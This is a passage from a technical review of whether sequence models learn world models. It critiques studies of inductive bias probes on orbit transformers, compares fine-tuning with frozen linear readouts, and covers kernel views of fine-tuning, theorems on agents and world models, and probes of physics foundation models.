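All four fit the training data perfectly. The correct output for (0, 1) is also 1, but only the frozen feature produces it, and an unlucky start makes the output negative.

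Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off in image models on ten pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. On familiar data, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and a linear readout 83%. On shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the readout 66%. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning everything worked better than either method, and on shifted data it scored about 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. In the example above, if the head starts at $v = 1$, fine-tuning has nothing left to change. The harm from ordinary fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features or more similar datasets, fine-tuning could be more accurate than the readout.

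This theory explains the new tests on unfamiliar systems better than it explains the original experiments. Vafa and colleagues tested force arrows on other points of the same eight orbits, and force magnitudes on points chosen for their similarity to the training data. Fine-tuning should do comparatively well on both. But with only about ten labels per planet, even the same orbit could include directions that the training points didn't cover.

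### Changes in the later blocks

Internò and colleagues compared the transformer's weights before and after fine-tuning. In the first five blocks (0 to 4), the size of the change was less than 2% of the size of the original weights. In blocks 5 to 10, it was about 10%.

They also compared the activations using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The score stayed near 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the later blocks that had changed most.

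Finally, they took the 20% of neurons whose weights changed most and found the one that correlated best with each physical quantity. After fine-tuning, the best correlation was about 0.15 lower for speed and for distance from the star, and unchanged for mass. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erased information about the changing quantities but kept the constant ones, and that the model could no longer express an inverse-square law because it had lost the distance.

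"Erased" is too strong for a drop of 0.15 in single neurons, since the network may still spread the same information over many of them. The low similarity score doesn't show erasure either, because it depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a model's activations vary equally along ten independent directions, and fine-tuning adds an eleventh with 16 times the variance without changing the other ten. The score drops to 0.19, although a linear readout could still recover everything it could before.

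Fitting a new linear readout to the fine-tuned model's activations would test this directly. If the readout still predicted force with a correlation near 0.9, that would show that the model kept the information through fine-tuning but didn't use it. Internò and colleagues don't report this check.

### An uneven comparison

In the replication's fine-tuning data, every star has the sun's mass. Internò and colleagues blame this for the damage, because a model can fit such data without tracking how force depends on the star's mass. A single mass is right for the solar-system experiment, where all eight planets orbit the sun, but it doesn't match the larger experiment as originally described, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The five strange formulas came from that larger experiment, so a lack of variety in star mass can't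 explain them.

The frozen readout seems to have had much better training data than the fine-tuned model. The appendix lists 10,000 training items for the readout, apparently whole trajectories, and describes them as drawn from the same range of systems as the pretraining data. If the fine-tuned model had only the labelled points from eight solar-system orbits, it would probably have done worse on unfamiliar stars even if fine-tuning had not damaged its activations.

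The last-layer tuning result also suggests that damage isn't the whole explanation. This method usually freezes everything below the output layer, so tuning can't overwrite the model's internal physics. Yet the correlation was only 0.65, and that shortfall from 0.91 is about 30% of the full drop to 0.05. Different training data could be responsible, or the force may be less accessible in the last layer than in the tenth block's input.

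The learning rate for full fine-tuning may also have been too high. The appendix gives it as 0.001, five times the value that worked best for Vafa and colleagues and twice the highest they tried, although it says the procedure followed theirs exactly. On Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, which Internò and colleagues interpret as a repulsive force instead of an attractive one. A model that had fitted about ten correct force vectors for Jupiter should not predict reversed forces on the rest of the same orbit, so this looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of fine-tuning.

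It isn't clear exactly what the readout predicted, either. Planet masses in the pretraining data vary by a factor of 10,000, and a light planet's path doesn't reveal its mass, so no readout could predict the full force on such planets with an average error of 25%. Probably either the test planets all had the same mass, or the researchers rescaled the forces within each sequence, as in the original arrow experiment. Either choice would make the task easier than the one that produced the five formulas.

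The fairest comparison would give the same labels to both methods. The study includes something close to that in its experiments on fluids.

### Stars, turbulence and a supernova

Internò and colleagues applied their readout to networks trained to predict the next state of three gas simulations: a turbulent layer that loses heat by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The readout estimates the gas's total internal energy by applying the same weights at every grid point and adding up the results. Every method was trained on simulations in the pretraining range and tested under unfamiliar conditions. The first column of the table gives each network's error in predicting the next state, and the other columns give average percentage errors for the energy.

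| Simulation | Error on next state | Frozen readout | Last-layer tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 36.9% | 32.5% | 41.2% |
| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 18.2% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| Supernova | 0.30 or more | 140.4% | 65.0% | 18.3% |

In the first two simulations, full fine-tuning was only three to four points worse than the readout. If fine-tuning generally destroyed the physics a network had learned, the gap should have been much larger. This suggests that the collapse in the orbit experiment had more to do with its data or training settings than with fine-tuning itself.

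The supernova result shows the opposite risk, that someone who tests only the fine-tuned network could credit pretraining with knowledge that came from the fine-tuning labels. The pretrained networks predicted the explosion badly, and the frozen readout found almost no trace of the energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the error was 18%, although the error varied widely between tests, with a reported spread of about 18 points.

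Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same labels, as Vafa and colleagues did for the walk and Othello, would guard against this mistake. The supernova networks also receive the gas's density, pressure and temperature, which largely determine its internal energy, so fine-tuning could teach a network to calculate the energy without teaching it how the explosion develops.

For a similar reason, the readout can make a model look better than it is. For the turbulent layer, symbolic regression on the readout's predictions gave an energy of $1.48P$ per unit volume, where $P$ is the pressure. The true value is $1.5P$, and Internò and colleagues count this as recovering a physical law. But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so the result mainly shows that the network kept it in a readable form. The raw-input baseline had a high error (58.5%), probably because it had to learn a separate weight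 for every grid point. A baseline that used the same weights everywhere, as the readout did, could have found $1.5P$ from the pressure alone.

For the red supergiant, the formula was $1.45P + 0.42\rho v_r^2$, where $\rho$ is the density and $v_r$ is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. The researchers defend the second term as a correction for kinetic energy and point out that its units are right. But their formula search penalised inconsistent units, so correct units are little evidence for the term. And the target was internal energy, which doesn't include the kinetic energy of moving gas.

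### The inverse-square term

Symbolic regression on the orbit readout gave a formula with the structure

$$F \approx \frac{0.1}{r^2} + \text{a residual in } r \text{ and the star's mass}$$

Internò and colleagues say that the residual vanishes, leaving Newton's inverse-square law. Readers can't check this because the paper prints the residual only as a sine with its argument omitted. The formula also lacks the product of the two masses, although omitting the planet's mass would be reasonable if all the test planets had the same mass.

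The search also returned two simpler formulas:

$$F \approx \frac{1}{1/r + 1.16}, \qquad F \approx \sin\big(\sin(\sin(0.07r) + 0.48)\big)$$

The first formula has the same form as the factor $1/(1/r + m_2)$ in one of the original five formulas, which Internò and colleagues label a distorted decay, so its force also grows with distance. If $r$ is in AU, the second formula's force rises until about 22 AU and then falls.

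These two formulas give values between about 0.2 and 0.85 over the pretraining range. If they describe the readout's output even roughly, the term $0.1/r^2$ contributes little beyond 1 AU, where it is always below 0.1. About 98% of the pretraining orbits have a semi-major axis of at least 1 AU, and for nearly all of these, most of the predicted force would have to come from the residual. So the readout's correlation of 0.91 is better evidence than the formula that the activations contain information about force.

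### Information that a model contains but may not use

A good force readout need not contradict *From Kepler to Newton*, which argues that the original model's map of positions is too poor for calculating distance. That map came from the vectors for the coordinate bins, before any block had processed them, while the force readout used activations from nine blocks later. Those blocks can turn a curved or tangled map into a simpler one. The advantage of non-linear readouts in the early blocks fits this explanation.

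The force readout still doesn't show that the model is Newtonian. Its correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. *From Kepler to Newton* reports an R² of about 0.9 for its long-context network and still calls that network Keplerian. The data differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a fairly good force readout is evidently compatible with either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model.

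Internò and colleagues acknowledge that their readouts are less precise than those from Liu's short-context networks, but argue that being able to extract force at all shows that the core laws emerge without special constraints. This claim goes further than their evidence, because a model can contain information about force without using it. For a given star and planet, force depends only on distance, so it may be readable from a network that tracks distance for some other purpose.

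Changing the activations would test whether the model uses the force, as similar changes tested whether a model trained on Othello uses the board. For a planet 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses, with observations six months apart, gravity shifts the next position about four bins from where straight-line motion would put it. If the model uses the force, removing it from the activations should move the predicted position outwards by about that much. With observations a week apart, the shift would be far too small to detect.

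A model that uses force to predict orbits might still not use it when learning a new task. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a transformer trained on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The model received only arbitrary city codes and answers, never coordinates, but a linear readout could recover a map of the world from its activations.

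Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on one task that included them. If the model had placed them on its map, it should have been able to use them in the other six tasks too. Fine-tuning on angles helped across all the tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Training on distances together with another task often gave worse results than training on the other task alone.

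Readouts suggest why. When the fine-tuning included distances, a readout fitted to the real cities misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't. A model that had the invented cities from the start of pretraining placed them as well as any others, so their location in the ocean wasn't the problem. Park interprets this to mean that fine-tuning stored the new cities outside the shared map, in activations that the other tasks don't use.

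Both sides of the orbit dispute may therefore be partly right. The frozen model may contain a usable description of the world that fine-tuning leaves intact but doesn't use. Park's evidence is correlational and comes from small models. He also mixed the original training data into the fine-tuning to prevent forgetting, which Vafa and colleagues don't report doing. But his experiment shows that a model with a readable map won't necessarily use it to learn something new.

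### How much testing a negative result needs

A 2025 workshop paper, *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, objects more generally that researchers who claim a model lacks a robust world model need either evidence from inside the model or an argument that their tests fully elicited its abilities. Otherwise, a poor result might mean only that the tests missed an ability the model has.

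Vafa and colleagues took some steps in this direction, such as tuning the learning rate and checking the labels with an oracle. But they relied on fine-tuning and didn't report results from simpler alternatives, such as fitting the head first or attaching it to a middle block. The frozen readout result makes it more likely that a better method exists, even though the comparison was uneven.

Full elicitation is an impossible standard if it means ruling out every other method, and how much evidence is enough depends on the claim. A researcher would have to search the orbit model's activations thoroughly to claim that it contains no information about force, but would only have to run a particular kind of fine-tuning competently to claim that the model doesn't extrapolate according to Newton's laws afterward. Vafa and colleagues mostly make the second kind of claim, although readers can easily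 take the question of what a model has "found" to be about what information it contains.

The best reply to Internò and colleagues is that people use pretrained models by adapting them. The inductive bias probe treats the model as a learning algorithm, so what happens during fine-tuning is part of what it measures. If ordinary fine-tuning makes a model lose or ignore its physics, a scientist who fine-tunes it for a new problem won't benefit from that physics. Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the study, but they had already distinguished between how a model learns and what its activations contain in their original paper.

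The reply is a good defence of testing adapted models, but it doesn't justify testing only one way of adapting them. A scientist could also fit a readout to the frozen model. This turns a dataset into predictions for new inputs, which is all the definition of $\hat{m}_D$ requires. Internò and colleagues didn't run the method in this form. They use the term "inductive bias probe" for full fine-tuning on a single physical quantity, while the original test of Newtonian state uses many different functions of the state.

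Researchers could repeat that test with frozen readouts, using the same 100 examples per dataset, and include an untrained transformer. If the pretrained model's curve moved close to the oracle's and the untrained model's didn't, full fine-tuning would be the main reason for the original failure. If the pretrained model's curve stayed poor, the force information in its activations would do little to help a learner with so few examples.

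## What the method assumes and where it can be used

An inductive bias probe can give very different results for the same orbit model depending on whether the tester trains a frozen readout or fine-tunes the whole model. The tester must also choose a list of states, a way to generate tasks and inputs, a set of admissible functions, a rule for comparing predictions, an oracle, and an optimiser with a budget.

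### Choices that can change the verdict

Four short walks on the line of five positions are enough to show how much these choices matter.

| Input | Moves | Position | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R, stay | 2 | stay |
| B | R, R, L | 2 | L |
| C | R, R, stay | 3 | stay |
| D | R, R, R, L | 3 | L |

Suppose a learner uses only the last token, so it gives one random label to A and C and a second random label to B and D. If the tester assumes the states are positions, the learner's R-IB (respecting state) is 0, because A and B share a position but get the same label only half the time. If the tester assumes the states are last tokens, the same predictions get perfect scores.

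Defining the states in too much detail also distorts the score. A learner that tracks the position perfectly always gives A and B the same label. If the state includes both the position and the last token, A and B count as different, and the learner's D-IB (distinguishing state) falls from 1 to 0.67.

The choice of inputs can hide a shortcut. If the held-out inputs are all like A or D, the position and the last token always change together, so the last-token learner gets a perfect score for tracking the position. Vafa and colleagues chose their Othello openings to avoid this kind of problem.

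D-IB also depends on how the labels are distributed. If a biased coin assigns the label 1 in 80% of cases, a perfect learner gives two different positions the same label 68% of the time, so its D-IB is only 0.64. Fitting an oracle to the same datasets would show that no learner could do better.

When the outputs are numbers, the result also depends on which functions the tester admits and which oracle the tester uses. Suppose a dataset gives 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 2, and the learner predicts 1 at position 3. If the tester admits only linear functions, the answer should be 2. If the tester also admits functions that level off, 1 is just as good. A nearest-neighbour oracle, which copies the output of the nearest labelled point, would also predict 1. Vafa and colleagues used a linear oracle for Newtonian state and a nearest-neighbour oracle for forces, so their two tests favour different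 kinds of extrapolation.

The test can be useless if the set of conversions $\mathcal{H}$ is too broad. For example, suppose each dataset's output is the position times a random number, and $\mathcal{H}$ includes multiplication by any constant. Doubling the output at position 2 then gives exactly the output at position 4, and the output at any position predicts the output at every other position equally well. The same is true for a learner that uses the square of the position, so the test gives the same result for that learner as for the oracle.

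An example shows the effect of the budget. The tester labels A and B as +1 and C as −1, and holds out D, which should get −1. Two networks each have one feature for the position (+1 for position 2, −1 for position 3) and one for the last token (+1 for "stay", −1 for L). The position feature is three times as strong as the last-token feature in the first network, and a third as strong in the second. A new output layer starts at zero and is fitted by gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with a learning rate of 0.02. The table gives each network's output for D.

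| Steps | Position feature stronger | Last-token feature stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.52 | +0.12 |
| 5 | −0.94 | +0.02 |
| 20 | −0.98 | −0.54 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

After five steps, only the first network seems to generalise by position, but after 100, both do. The number of steps doesn't always matter this much, and for most of the Othello models, going beyond 50 made little difference.

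### Equal predictions, different biases

The method assumes that a pretrained model has one inductive bias, which adaptation reveals. The two networks in the example make this doubtful, because they learn the new task differently even though their next-token predictions could be exactly the same. Tripling a feature and dividing the weights applied to it by three leaves the output unchanged.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this parameter non-identifiability. Different weights can compute the same function, so they have the same loss on any pretraining data, but fine-tuning may change them differently. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Hong Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed, so the larger network can reach the same pretraining loss with different weights. Training favoured weights in a flatter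 region, where small changes barely raise the loss, and this changed accuracy after fine-tuning by 10%.

Models with the same loss can also extrapolate differently without any fine-tuning. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then tested them on prompts that break the pattern, such as "abaa". On average, the models still balanced the two letters in 43.7% of their completions. By adding extra helpful or misleading training data, the researchers produced models with the same test loss that balanced the letters at very different rates.

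They also proved a similar result for learning from examples in a prompt. For a simplified kind of pretraining text, a model can fail to learn correctly from such examples even if its predictions on the text as a whole are arbitrarily close to those of a model that does.

Next-token accuracy doesn't determine a model's inductive bias, which is a good reason to test the bias directly. It also means that each result applies only to the weights and adaptation recipe tested. To make a general claim about transformers trained on orbits, researchers would have to repeat the test on several models pretrained from different random initializations.

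Even a single set of weights may behave as if it had several biases. In Park's experiment with invented cities, how far fine-tuning on one task helped with the others depended heavily on the task. However, Park also found that transformers trained on two or three geometry tasks developed similar activations even when the models had no task in common (about 0.85 in the middle and later layers, where 1 means the same pattern), which suggests that varied training leads to a shared map.

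The benefits of the distance task didn't spread to the other tasks, and models trained on distance alone had also shown unusual activations. It is odd that the activations of single-task models should help predict the behaviour of a model trained on all seven tasks, and Park doesn't have a mechanism to explain it.

The inductive bias probe averages over many random tasks, which could hide differences between types of task. If a model generalised by the true state on half the tasks and by a shortcut on the rest, its average score would look like that of a model with a weak bias towards the state on every task. Scoring each type of task separately would reveal the difference.

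### Why some inputs move together

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a simple formula describes how training on one input affects the others. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $\nabla f(x)$ list how sensitive that output is to each weight. One step of gradient descent on a labelled input $x'$ changes the output for $x$ by about

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

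where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ is the slope of the loss at $x'$, which for half the squared error is the prediction minus the label. The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. If $K(x,x')$ is large and positive, the two outputs move together. If it is zero, training on $x'$ leaves $x$ alone, and if it is negative, the outputs move in opposite directions.

In the example with two networks, A and B share a position. $K(A,B)$ is 8 in the network where the position feature is stronger and −8 in the network where the last-token feature is stronger. Training on A therefore moves the outputs for A and B in the same direction in the first network and in opposite directions in the second. $K(A,C)$ has the reverse signs. The features determine these values before the tester supplies any labels.

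A linear readout with enough data would find the position perfectly in both networks. The readout's success depends on whether the activations contain the position, while the first steps of fine-tuning depend on how strong the position feature is compared with other features. This could explain why Othello models represent the board accurately in their activations but have a weak bias towards it on new tasks.

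Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, checked how well the formula describes real fine-tuning. They used the language model RoBERTa on 14 tasks, such as judging sentiment, with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, fitting the labels with the kernel alone consistently performed at least 90% as well as fine-tuning. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also behaved roughly as the formula predicts, with a kernel that changed little during training.

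The kernel worked best when the task was posed to resemble pretraining, for example by having the model fill in "great" or "terrible" after a film review. On some tasks, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was at most 3 points in this format but grew to as much as 16 points when the researchers attached a new output layer instead. Their theorem doesn't cover a new layer with random weights, because that layer's initial errors don't shrink as the network gets wider.

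Fine-tuning for board labels or forces presumably requires a new output layer, since neither task resembles predicting the next token. The kernel may then describe only the first steps, before the pretrained features start to change. With little compute, a tester could still calculate $K$ for many pairs of inputs before fine-tuning and check whether it is larger for pairs that share a state. If it isn't, a poor score after brief fine-tuning would be unsurprising.

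### When competence requires a world model

Some theorems show that a sufficiently capable system must have a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved this for agents that pursue many goals in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the rules never change. A goal can have up to $n$ steps, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

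Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A tester who sees only the agent's choices can find an estimate $\hat P$ such that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 when $n = 50$ and 0.024 when $n = 1{,}000$.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take action $a$ in state $s$ a set number of times, say 100. To achieve one goal, it must land in $s'$ at most $k$ times, and to achieve the other, more than $k$ times. The agent has to commit to a goal with its first action, so a capable agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. The tester raises $k$ until the agent switches. If it switches at around $k = 30$, then $P$ is about 0.3.

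Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A second theorem shows that if an agent only has to achieve goals about the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. The argument for the first theorem therefore requires planning over several steps.

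*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe their environment only partly and to agents that choose actions at random, though for the latter the failure rate $\delta$ must be below one half. The extended result requires competence at far fewer goals, but the agent still has to act and pursue goals.

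The orbit transformer does neither, and planetary states are continuous, so these theorems don't apply to it. Even if they did, they wouldn't settle the dispute. The world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is a rule for what happens next, and an accurate orbit predictor already has something equivalent for planetary positions. The inductive bias probe instead tests whether the model uses the underlying state on new tasks, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the information in its policy.

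Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved a result closer to this question in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They consider a model trained on several tasks that depend on hidden variables, each with two possible values. If the model favours functions of low degree, in which each term multiplies together only a few variables, it recovers the hidden variables under mild assumptions, even when the tasks are complicated functions of those variables.

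A small example shows why several tasks can help a model learn the hidden variables. Suppose the hidden variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each +1 or −1, and the model receives $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 z_2$. If the only task is to predict $z_1$, the target has degree 1 in either pair of variables, so the model gains nothing by computing $z_2$. If a second task is to predict $z_2$, its target has degree 1 in the hidden variables but degree 2 in the inputs, because $z_2 = x_1 x_2$. With both tasks, a preference for low degree therefore favours representing the hidden variables.

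This theorem doesn't cover the orbit transformer either, because that model had continuous variables and only one pretraining task, predicting the next position. The theorem does give some support to Liu's suggestion of more varied pretraining. But Zhang and colleagues also found that recovery is sensitive to the architecture, so variety alone may not be enough.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, found a similar effect in experiments with four hidden coordinates. A model that had to predict a single combination of the coordinates represented little of the full state (R² of 0.10), while a model that had to predict all four reached 0.765. As the number of independent combinations increased from one to four, so did the number of coordinates that the model represented.

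### The tester has to name a candidate

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a world model someone has already proposed, not discover an unknown one. They had to think of the next-token partition before they could test it. If a model grouped inputs in a way the tester hadn't thought of, it would score poorly on every candidate, and the tester would learn only that none of them fits.

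Trying every possible grouping of inputs is impractical, since even ten inputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The tester needs some idea of what pretraining would lead a model to represent, and the true state of the world can be a bad guide. In one of Vakalis's environments, a hidden coefficient affected how each sequence varied over time. A model could in principle have estimated it from the sequence, but tracking it would have improved next-token loss by only about 0.3%. After next-token training, linear readouts didn't find the coefficient in any part of the model that Vakalis checked. They did find it in a similar model that was also trained to predict the coefficient.

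Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory, and it covers one environment. But it suggests that, before testing a model, the tester could estimate how much each variable in the postulated state improves next-token predictions. If most of the variables barely improve them, a poor score would be weak evidence about the model's ability to learn a world model when prediction requires one.

Vafa and colleagues called for methods that construct the implicit world model automatically, but no one seems to have published one for sequence models. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues comes closest, since it recovers transition probabilities from behaviour alone. But it needs an agent that pursues goals, and the tester has to supply the list of states, which is the information missing here.

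One could give random labels to individual sequences, without assuming any states, and fine-tune many copies of the model, each on a different set of labeled sequences. The model treats held-out inputs alike if they keep getting the same label as each other, and a clustering program could then group them. The kernel $K$ could provide a rough version of these groups without any fine-tuning. Someone would still have to work out what the members of each group have in common, and a model that relies on many overlapping shortcuts might not produce clear groups.

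### Few uses beyond orbits and games

No one appears to have published an inductive bias probe of a foundation model for weather, proteins or single cells, and there are no clear examples for fluids or video either. The gas simulations in *The Observer Effect in World Models* come closest, but they cover only one physical quantity.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five model architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics. Each architecture had one version trained from scratch and pretrained versions in three sizes. The study varied the training mixture and tested the models in 25 regimes, for 60,000 measurements in total. The models did well in some regimes and badly in others, and neither pretraining nor greater size reliably removed these weaknesses. But the benchmark tests the models only on forecasting.

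Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined systems that learn to control a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole on it and a jointed arm. These systems have an explicit internal state and a learned rule for updating it after each action. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the true rule for how the environment changes, $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ the learned rule, and $\mathbf{r}$ the map from true states to internal ones. The learned rule is consistent with the environment if

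$$\hat{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{r}(s), a) = \mathbf{r}(\mathbf{f}(s,a))$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. In other words, predicting the next internal state should give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding what the system observes.

The researchers measured this over 1,000 episodes per environment, with four training runs for each set-up. Two of the three systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, often earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon went wrong. When the systems worked from images of the cart and pole, their predictions drifted from the true motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Readouts generally recovered positions well, with errors up to 7% of those from a shuffled control, but velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%.

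This test compares the system's predicted internal state with the one it later computes from observations, so the tester doesn't need to know the true state. That would help with weather or video. But a system whose internal state contains almost no information can pass easily, because there is little to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also used readouts of the true state, which they could get from the simulator. The test also doesn't show whether a system can use its internal state to learn a new task.

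An inductive bias probe could work with partial knowledge of the state if the tester used only pairs of inputs known to share a state. For example, chemists can write the same molecule as text in several ways, and "CCO" and "OCC" both stand for ethanol in a common notation. Any property of the molecule should be the same for both strings, even if the full physics is unknown. The tester could fine-tune a chemistry model on many small datasets of molecular properties and measure how often it gives such pairs the same answer. The test would probably find failures, since Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yan, Chen and Cho found that language models make inconsistent predictions for different descriptions of the same molecule.

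A test like this would measure only whether the model respects the state, so the tester would also need pairs of molecules with known differences in the properties being tested. For weather and fluids, researchers could instead pretrain on simulations, where they know the whole state, and generate the small datasets from it. The result would apply directly only to the simulated world, and fine-tuning 100 copies of a large model would take a lot of compute. Fitting the small datasets with readouts from one frozen copy would take much less, but it would test a different way of adapting the model.
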